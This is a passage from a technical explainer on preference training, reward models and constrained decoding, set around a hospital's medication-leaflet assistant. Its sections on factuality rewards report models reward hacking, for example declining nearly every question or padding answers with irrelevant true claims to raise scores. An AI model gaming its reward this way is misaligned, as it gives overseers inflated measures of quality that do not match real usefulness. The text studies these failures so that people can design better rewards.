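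$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}).$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how closely the model must keep to the reference. The best possible solution is

$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

This optimum differs from that of SFT, where the model repeats a fault as often as the demonstrators commit it. Suppose 2% of the reference model's leaflets state a dose without a source, $\beta$ is 0.25, and rewards are equal except that these leaflets score 1 point lower. At the optimum, their odds fall by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and their share drops from 2% to 0.04%.

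DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $\beta \log (P^*/P_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so *Direct Preference Optimization* substitutes the language model's own probabilities into the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

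The margin $m$ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the preferred answer $y_w$. The gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected answer $y_l$, both with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. The simpler baseline that produced meaningless text did not use this weight.

### One DPO update on an unverified claim

Suppose a patient asks about a rare antibiotic. The preferred answer is "Take it with food. The usual dose is on the label." The rejected answer is "Take it with food. The usual dose is 500 mg", a dose nobody has verified. The answers are identical up to the word "is", so the log-probabilities of the shared text cancel and that text doesn't affect the update. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the model is certain of the remaining tokens once it has written "on" or "500".

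Before the first step, the model is identical to the reference model, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The last column shows the probabilities after a step that changes the scores by ten times the derivatives.

| Next token after "The usual dose is" | Before | Derivative of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
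| 500 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.44 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |

The update lowers the probability of the unverified 500 mg claim and doubles the probability of the preferred alternative. It also makes "250" more likely, because some of the probability removed from "500" goes there. Nobody has verified the 250 mg dose either, and the preference pair includes no judgment of it.

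In a real leaflet, more text would follow the claim. Even if the later paragraphs are the same in both versions, they follow different prefixes, so their contributions to the update don't cancel exactly. The update therefore makes good paragraphs less likely when they come after a bad sentence. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO gives every token of the rejected answer the same weight, whether or not that token caused the rejection. The method gives less weight to tokens whose penalty appears to interfere with the preferred behaviour.

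DPO also keeps widening the gap between the two answers for a long time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to a fifth of its starting value only when $m$ reaches 22 nats. By then, the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

### Likelihood displacement

In the example, each token's score could move independently, so the preferred answer had to become more likely. In a real model, the preferred answer can become less likely during DPO, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

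It can happen because a model scores every token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the same internal state. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training can move the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also changes the score of every other token whose vector is not perpendicular to that direction.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
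|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1.0 | −0.50 | 85% | 73% |
| Never | −1.5 | −0.75 | 5% | 3% |
| Yes | +1.0 | +0.50 | 10% | 23% |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, so the state moves in the positive direction. The loss falls because "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 17, but the probability of "Yes" rises the most.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They fine-tuned each model briefly, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. Training to prefer "Yes" to "No" also reduced the probability of "Yes", but harmless variants such as lowercase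 "yes" gained instead.

The effect can make a model do the opposite of what the training intended. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their theory predicts that displacement is worst when the model represents the two answers similarly. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, their measure of similarity is

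$$s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_w\|^2.$$

Removing the pairs with the highest values prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term for the preferred answer. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also links the problem to pairs that differ by only a few edits. For the hospital, pairs that differ in one unverified claim show most precisely what is wrong, but they are also the riskiest to train on. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against filtering because the discarded pairs may still contain useful information.

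*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) discusses a related failure, DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers towards zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of rejected answers concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. The DPO loss can improve while the model gets worse, so the validation loss on preferred answers is also worth tracking during training.

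### Rewards for the model's own answers

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it may never correct the shift towards "250 mg". A method that samples from the current model will eventually generate that answer and penalise it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys theoretical results that support this distinction. To guarantee finding the best model, methods such as DPO need data covering whatever any candidate model might write, whereas reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best model would write, because it generates the rest itself.

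GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers about the antibiotic. Three state an unverified dose and get a reward of 0, and one refers the patient to the label and gets 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are −0.58 for each of the three and +1.73 for the other. If all four had stated a dose, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

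For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the software sampled the answer. A token in answer $i$ then contributes

$$J = \begin{cases} A_i \min(\rho,\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i \ge 0, \\ A_i \max(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

GRPO averages $J$ over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. Training maximises this average minus the same penalty as before, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The limits $1+\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ remove the incentive to change a token's probability by much more than a share $\varepsilon$ in one round.

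PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to predict the reward from each point in the text, which is difficult when the reward arrives only after the last token. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. As Lambert explains, this saves memory, but developers often sample many more answers per prompt because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on school mathematics and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

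### One score for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This does little harm in a short answer, but in a long one it makes it hard to tell which part earned the score. Suppose a judge scores each of a leaflet's eight paragraphs out of 10 and adds up the scores. One leaflet has seven excellent paragraphs scoring 9 each and one paragraph with a wrong dose scoring 2, for a total of 65. Another has eight sound paragraphs scoring 8 each, for a total of 64. If the group contains only these two leaflets, training makes every token of the first more likely, including the wrong dose.

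Over many samples, such accidents tend to average out. But if the scores of eight paragraphs vary independently and by the same amount, each paragraph accounts for only an eighth of the variance in the total. The rest is mostly noise for judging that paragraph, and it grows with the length of the document.

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SH-PRM, a method that scores each section of a report separately. The reports have three to six sections of about 1,500 tokens each. The model receives a question, an outline and all the earlier sections, and writes eight versions of the next section. Gemini-2.5-Flash scores each version from 0 to 5 on adherence to the section title, coherence with the preceding text and relevance to the question. The reward is the average of the three scores, and GRPO compares the eight versions with each other. All eight share the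 same prefix, so the quality of other sections cannot affect the comparison.

The table shows overall scores on DeepResearch Bench. Xu and colleagues gave all the models the same reference documents so that differences in searching would not affect the results.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| Best of eight answers, no training | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
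| GRPO, one reward per document | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| GRPO, one overall score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| SH-PRM, three scores per section | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

On Qwen3 32B, rewarding whole documents barely improved the score, while SH-PRM raised it by about 3 points. Most of that gain came from replacing the judge's single overall rating with three specific ones, which added 2.36 points. Moving from documents to sections added only 0.45. When Xu and colleagues left out relevance, the score fell to 35.03, lower than without any training.

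A separate control on Qwen3 8B gives better evidence for scoring sections individually. It added up the same kind of section scores and gave every section the total. Even with a larger sampling budget, it reached only 34.16, compared with 35.61 for SH-PRM. Xu and colleagues conclude that noise alone does not explain the weakness of document rewards.

The same judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, supplied the rewards and graded the results, so some of the gain over the untrained models may reflect its tastes. A different judge put the three main versions of Qwen3 8B in the same order. Three human annotators also ranked reports on all 100 tasks. They preferred SH-PRM to the untrained model in 60% of comparisons and to the document reward in 56%, a real but modest advantage. (The average ranks in the paper, 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72, cannot all be correct, because three ranks must add up to 6.)

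SH-PRM also stops a section's later consequences from affecting its reward. If a report introduces three exceptions on page one but lists two on page four, only the section on page four can lose points. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant for mathematics that avoids this by crediting each step with its own reward and those of all later steps. The earlier sections in SH-PRM's training prompts came from finished reference reports, so the model was trained on prefixes it had not written, as in teacher forcing. The coherence score measures whether the logic is smooth and the transition natural, but none of the three scores measures whether a statement is true or contradicts something several pages back.

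### What reward models think of length

People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and a reward model can learn to value the length itself. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much this mattered in models of the time by training seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, once with a learned reward and once with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared the results with the model after SFT.

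| Questions | Wins over SFT, learned reward | Wins over SFT, length reward | Share of the learned reward's gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 58% | 59% | 53% |
| Dialogue (RLCD) | 63% | 64% | 27% |

A reward based only on length therefore reproduced nearly all of the apparent improvement. However, the added length itself did not fully explain the improvement. On general questions, the learned reward lengthened answers from 100 tokens to 230, while the length reward produced answers of only 118 tokens that won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave answers of 141 tokens, but they won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the reference model prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by being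 more descriptive.

They also tried to remove the bias by balancing the preference data, so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On general questions, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Optimisation amplifies even a small bias in the reward. If padding adds 0.3 points to an answer's reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best solution multiplies the odds of padding by $e^3$, or about 20. A model that used to pad half of its answers would then pad about 95% of them.

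Developers have since worked on this problem, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a major benchmark. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, had a language model make them wordier, and checked how often each reward model still preferred them to wrong solutions. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a concise wrong solution over a long correct one. A hospital that trains a model on such a reward could get leaflets that are too short.

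Other biases in the reward models affect truthfulness. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Training on these rewards discourages a model from admitting uncertainty, even though the rule against unverified claims requires it to. When a user had suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred that answer between 24% and 63% of the time, on questions they could otherwise judge correctly.

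Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward models. They computed the average difference between a reward model's internal states for hedged and direct answers, then removed that component from every state before the model calculated its score. This reduced the biases against hedging, and similar corrections worked for length and for an answer's position in a list. The method did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the corresponding component also weakened the models' preference for correct suggestions. A weak preference for the writing style of particular language models also remained. The study measured only the reward models, so it does not show how much of each bias a language model would pick up in training.

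### Rewards for truth

Several methods try to make models more truthful by basing the reward on fact-checking instead. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five of them but did not fully reproduce the published results of any.

| Method | Training after SFT | What earns a reward | Result in the original set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | A high share of supported claims | More accurate, but less helpful than published |
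| FactAlign | KTO, which uses single answers labelled good or bad | An F1 score above the model's own average | Released model improved, retrained model got worse |
| KnowRL | GRPO | A correct short answer, or declining to answer | Higher score, mostly by declining |
| FactGRPO | A variant of GRPO | Many supported claims, few unsupported ones | Small gain in precision, fewer supported claims |
| FAITH | PPO | A correct short answer, given what the model seems to know | About a quarter of the published gain |

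The successes were limited. In the reproduction, FLAME scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than standard SFT and DPO, compared with a published gain of 5.6. The original paper reported no loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against the standard version, but the rate in the reproduction was 37.7%. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its base model and 6% more supported ones, in answers with about the same number of claims. The improvement persisted when Amatya and colleagues checked the claims against Wikipedia instead of the web. Their retrained version of FactAlign got worse, possibly because it used a smaller model and left out some general training data.

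KnowRL shows how a score can rise while a model becomes less useful. On 500 short questions, the released model's score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as published, but the score counts only the questions a model attempts. The share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two. The reward encourages declining because a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 1. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $3p - 1$ points on average, so declining earns more when $p$ is below two thirds. In several of the reproduction runs, the model ended up declining nearly everything.

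Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions and two kinds of long answer. The table shows results for one set of short questions and one kind of long answer. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | TruthfulQA, correct | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, relevant claims only |
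|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method was significantly better than the base model overall, but two results on biographies were statistically significant once the researchers excluded irrelevant claims. FactGRPO's F1 score rose by 0.017, a small fraction of the published improvement. FAITH's precision rose because its SFT stage, which used short answers as demonstrations, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The later reward did not restore the length.

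The models had increased their rewards through format, length or brevity. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure. FactGRPO's main reward is $S/(1 + T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. A leaflet with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.73. Adding a true but useless sentence about the manufacturer's history raises the score to 0.75. In the experiment, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims.

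Using fixed data or the model's own current answers made little difference. Training after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points. Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT had already settled the format and length of the answers, leaving little for the reward to change. The evidence used to check answers mattered more than the training method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

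These experiments do not rule out better results at a larger scale. They used one model with eight billion parameters, trained only small added matrices and ran each method once. FactGRPO ran for about a tenth of its published training steps. But the reward formulas themselves favor filler and declining to answer, so longer training would not remove that bias.

### Correcting the preference labels

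Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, report much larger gains with a different approach. They start from the observation that people often prefer a fluent false answer to a plain true one, and DPO then teaches the model to prefer it too. Their method, F-DPO, has GPT-4o-mini label every answer in the preference data as factual or false. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then changes the loss to

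$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta (m - \lambda \Delta h)\big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 100$, the push on such a pair is still as strong at a margin of 100 nats as in standard DPO at the start of training.

The table shows the share of answers to held-out prompts that the judge scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

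| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO improved on standard DPO in all seven and on the original model in all but the smallest Gemma. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of FLAME, standard DPO also lowered the biography score, from 53.9 to 51.6.

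GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers, so the models may have learned to produce what GPT-4o-mini rates as factual, although its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA provides better evidence because it needs no judge. On that test, Qwen2.5 14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO reduced its accuracy to 47.2% and SFT on factually correct demonstrations reduced it to 39.3%.

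These results do not directly contradict the reproduction, which did not include F-DPO. The tests also differ, since Amatya and colleagues counted claims and checked each against search results, whereas Chaduvula and colleagues had a judge give each answer one score. Choosing the true option from a list is easier than writing a page without an error. Chaduvula and colleagues also describe the trained model's answers as more cautious and concise, and an answer with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Counting the supported claims per answer would show whether the model had become more accurate or just said less. Nobody has yet reproduced F-DPO independently.

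### Which properties have a good enough reward?

A reward has to be more reliable than a filter for demonstrations, because training makes the outputs it wrongly favours more common. Suppose 2% of a model's leaflets state an unverified dose, half of them in digits and half in words, and the hospital's checker recognises only digits. Filtering the demonstrations with this checker leaves about 1% with a violation, and a well-fitted SFT model will reproduce that rate. Now suppose the hospital instead uses the checker as a reward, with a 1-point penalty, alongside a reward model that scores answers with a dose 0.5 points higher because they seem more helpful. With $\beta = 0.25$, doses in digits almost disappear, but the odds of a dose in words rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7, so the overall violation rate rises from 2% to 7%.

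The safest properties to train on are therefore those a program can check exactly, such as a stated length, a required heading, the final answer to a calculation, or whether code passes its tests. In *LARFT*, for example, Zhang, Du and colleagues rewarded answers for coming close to the word count stated in the prompt, and Qwen2.5 7B became much better at meeting stated lengths. Only an answer with exactly the requested number of words can earn full marks from that reward. Even then, the hospital needs a separate measure of content.

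Faithfulness to an approved document is a promising next target for reward training. A judge can compare each claim with the document, so the reward does not depend on search results, which caused problems for the factuality methods. The reward must also penalize missing required facts, or the model can score well with a very short answer that omits them. No reward for truth without a reference document is yet both reliable and hard to exploit. F-DPO's labels may be good enough for common misconceptions, but a judge that lacks information about the dose of a rare antibiotic cannot correctly label claims about it.

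Training on section scores has made long documents better organised and more relevant, to a degree that people notice. Consistency between distant pages needs a separate reward. In a leaflet, a program could extract every dose and compare them, but contradictions in a story or an argument are much harder to detect. There is also no dependable reward for choosing a suitable length when the reader has not asked for one, because current reward models sometimes favour answers that are too long and sometimes ones that are too short. The hospital could collect comparisons in which a hurried patient and a pharmacy student are given the same two answers, so that the longer answer loses with the patient and wins with the student. A reward model that always favoured one length would be wrong on half of these comparisons.

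## What can constrained decoding guarantee?

Constrained decoding can make it impossible for a model's output to break a rule about the form of the text, while preference training and reinforcement learning only make violations less likely. Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the software may sample and does not change the model's parameters.

### Masking one token at a time

Suppose the hospital's assistant fills in a form that another program reads. The form uses JSON, a format that pairs each field name with a value. A schema lists the fields and the kind of value each accepts, such as a whole number for the dose.

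Before generation, the software compiles the schema into a grammar that defines every permitted text. During generation, it tracks how much of the form is complete, usually with two components that *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes. A lexer tracks progress within the current word or number, and a parser tracks the position in the overall structure.

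If $L$ is the set of permitted texts and $x$ is the text so far, a token $v$ is allowed when some continuation $y$ makes $xvy$ a member of $L$. Write $A(x)$ for the set of allowed tokens. The software gives all other tokens a probability of zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

$$P_C(v \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(v \mid x)}{Z(x)} \ \text{ for } v \in A(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{u \in A(x)} P_\theta(u \mid x).$$

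For example, suppose the model has reached the dose field and gives "250" a probability of 0.4, "500" 0.2, "about" 0.3 and a quotation mark 0.1. The field allows only a number, so $Z$ is 0.6. Dividing by $Z$ raises the probability of "250" to 0.67 and of "500" to 0.33. The decoder blocks the end token until the form is complete.

Masking can be fast. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) timed two popular tools on five small models. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took several seconds on average to compile a schema, and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex one.

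### When the guarantee holds

If the mask is correct, every finished output follows the schema, whatever the model's training or prompt. But the software must first be able to compile the schema, and the model must finish the output before it reaches the maximum length. The mask does not account for how much space is left.

Even with constrained decoding, models can fail to produce valid output for large schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of late 2025 on extracting data from 35 documents into JSON. When the schema was only part of the prompt, 51% of the 210 outputs were valid. With the providers' structured-output modes, which rely on constrained decoding, 37% were.

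Most of the net fall came from one schema for résumés. Without structured mode, the models produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts, but all three providers rejected the schema in structured mode because each supports only some features of the schema language. The models produced no valid output in either mode for a financial report schema with 369 fields. Structured mode helped in some cases. On research papers, which require long lists of citations, it raised GPT-5.2's share of correct fields from 6% to 51%.

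### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask checks whether a token can lead to a permitted text, but not how likely the model is to go on to write that text. Suppose the form's timing field accepts only "before breakfast" and "with food". The model starts with "before" 90% of the time, but usually follows it with "meals", and with "breakfast" only 1% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it writes "with food".

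| First word | Probability | Chance of a permitted text | Share of outputs under masking | Share of the model's own permitted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| with | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 92% |

Both first words are allowed, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged. After "before", the mask blocks "meals" and forces "breakfast". As a result, 90% of forms contain "before breakfast", which the model would have written less than 1% of the time without the mask.

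The last column shows the result if the model wrote freely and the software kept only permitted texts. Permitted texts would make up 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109 of all outputs, and 92% of them would say "with food". This restricted distribution preserves the model's relative probabilities for complete permitted texts, but those probabilities may favor the wrong entry. For some medicines, "before breakfast" may be better because it is closer to "before meals".

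*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking matches the restricted distribution only when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a permitted text. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the measured gap for Qwen3 8B was between 0.17 and 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 permitted texts, and 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets.

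SFT can reduce this distortion. If fine-tuning on completed forms raised the chance of "breakfast" after "before" to 98%, masking would give "before breakfast" a share of 90.0%, compared with 89.8% in the restricted distribution.

### Correcting the distortion

Let $\Phi(xv)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after $xv$, produces a permitted text. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by this future validity:

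$$P^*(v \mid x) \propto P_\theta(v \mid x)\,\Phi(xv).$$

In the example, this gives weights of 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1, which normalize to the 8% and 92% in the table. For general grammars, Nie and colleagues prove that computing $\Phi$ exactly belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

Rejection sampling avoids this calculation, since the software only has to discard texts that break the grammar and try again. It would need about nine attempts per form in the example. It would be impractical for the bracket strings, where the chance of a permitted text was about one in ten million.

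Other methods estimate $\Phi$. Nie and colleagues tested a low-compute estimate that looks one token ahead. It reduced the gap for bracket strings by only 14% and made results worse for some JSON formats. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small predictor for each grammar. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model and record which ones are valid. The predictor learns to estimate $\Phi$ from the lexer state, the parser state and the candidate token.

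On 14 grammars for short formal expressions, a simple version of the predictor cut the average KL divergence from the restricted distribution from 0.16 to 0.04. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking alone. A method that learns the correction during generation took 16.6 seconds per output and was less accurate after the 100 samples the researchers could run. Results on four database queries were mixed, with the simple predictor doing worse than masking alone on one.

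Training can also reduce the need for correction. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that would normally write "great" or "huge" before "success". The grammar forbids both words, so the software picks "real", and the text becomes "real disaster". The paper's method uses reinforcement learning to train the model on outputs generated under the grammar's mask. The reward, computed with a frozen copy of the model, is higher when the output is likely given the input and the input is easy to reconstruct from the output. On three tasks, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over masking and choosing the most likely allowed token, with no extra computation per output after training.

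### Does a required format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute over quality by reporting that format restrictions impaired reasoning. GPT-4o mini solved 94.6% of school mathematics problems in ordinary text and 87.0% in JSON mode. In one task, every JSON response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Restrictions often improved classification, where the model only chooses from a list.

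Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not equivalent. One prompt for JSON mode did not mention JSON or name the required fields. On a task of joining the last letters of four names, Llama 3 8B scored 73% without a mask and 77% with one, using the same improved prompt. Kurt's company makes Outlines, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection about prompts is sound.

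Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately in six open models. Asking for a format in the prompt reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking accounted for 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy from the request alone, but masking for formats other than JSON badly impaired one of them, GPT-5.4 nano.

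In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models, holding the prompt and expected format fixed, and found that masking matched or improved accuracy. The table shows results for the last-letter task. The models reasoned freely, and the software masked only the final answer.

| Model | No mask | JSON format enforced | JSON format and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
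| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

Enforcing the format helped only the model that often got the format wrong. The larger gains came from constraints that included information about the answer. For example, one model reasoned correctly that the letters were a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". With a four-letter limit, it wrote "aady".

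Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer $y^*$ if the grammar permits it and the preceding reasoning is fixed. Multiplying the masked probabilities over the answer's tokens gives

$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P_\theta(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P_\theta(y^*),$$

because each $Z_t$ is at most 1.

This is compatible with the distortion, because the proof compares masking with free writing, while the distortion is measured against the restricted distribution. If "with food" is the correct entry, the model writes it 10% of the time with or without the mask, but 92% of the texts kept by rejection sampling would contain it. Masking also makes errors harder to notice. Without the mask, 89% of outputs contain "before meals", which the receiving program would reject, but masking replaces it with a valid entry that may be wrong.

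The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, and this scoring rule can greatly change the measured effect of constrained decoding. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small models. Enforcing a schema reduced accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0% when correct answers counted even in malformed JSON, but only from 12.0% to 11.0% when they had to be in usable JSON.

Another of Ray's results seems to contradict the proof. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All its outputs were valid with and without an enforced schema, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%, mostly because meeting lengths were wrong. With the same prompt and settings, a mask that permitted the original texts could not have caused this drop. Either something other than the mask differed, or the grammar blocked texts that the validity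 check accepted, for example by requiring a different order of fields.

The proof also does not apply when the format changes the reasoning. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo found that constrained decoding often helped base models but frequently harmed instruction-tuned ones on generation tasks. It is safer to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that writing freely and then reformatting in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Switching to the mask within a single output takes less computation, and added fewer than 15 tokens in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

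### Valid form, wrong content

Chavan scored form and content separately on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt and calling software functions. The table compares unconstrained generation with masking by XGrammar.

| Model | Valid form, free | Valid form, masked | Content score, free | Content score, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
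| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Masking removed every error of form and some errors of content. For instance, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were correct.

Other errors remained. One request required both a web search and an email, but the smallest model called only the search function, with or without the mask. The schema allowed a single call, so the output was valid. A stricter schema could have required two calls, but only if the developer had known beforehand that this request needed both. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls and received full marks under the mask, although the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the content score for function calls measured only whether the required parts were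 present.

The study is small, but larger models also produce valid output with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from text. Almost all outputs followed the schema, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right. One output listed an "American country music artist" although the source did not give the nationality. The test is strict, since it counts "United States" as wrong when the expected value is "American".

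The most useful figure for the hospital is therefore the share of forms that are valid but wrong. In Ray's main experiment, enforcing the schema raised this share from 49.5% to 88.9%. A dashboard that tracked only validity would have shown an improvement from 61.5% to 100%.

### Which domain rules fit in a grammar?

A rule is easiest to enforce when a program can check it from the text alone, but a mask can also use information from the context if the software builds a new grammar for each request.

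| Hospital rule | What a mask can guarantee | What it leaves open |
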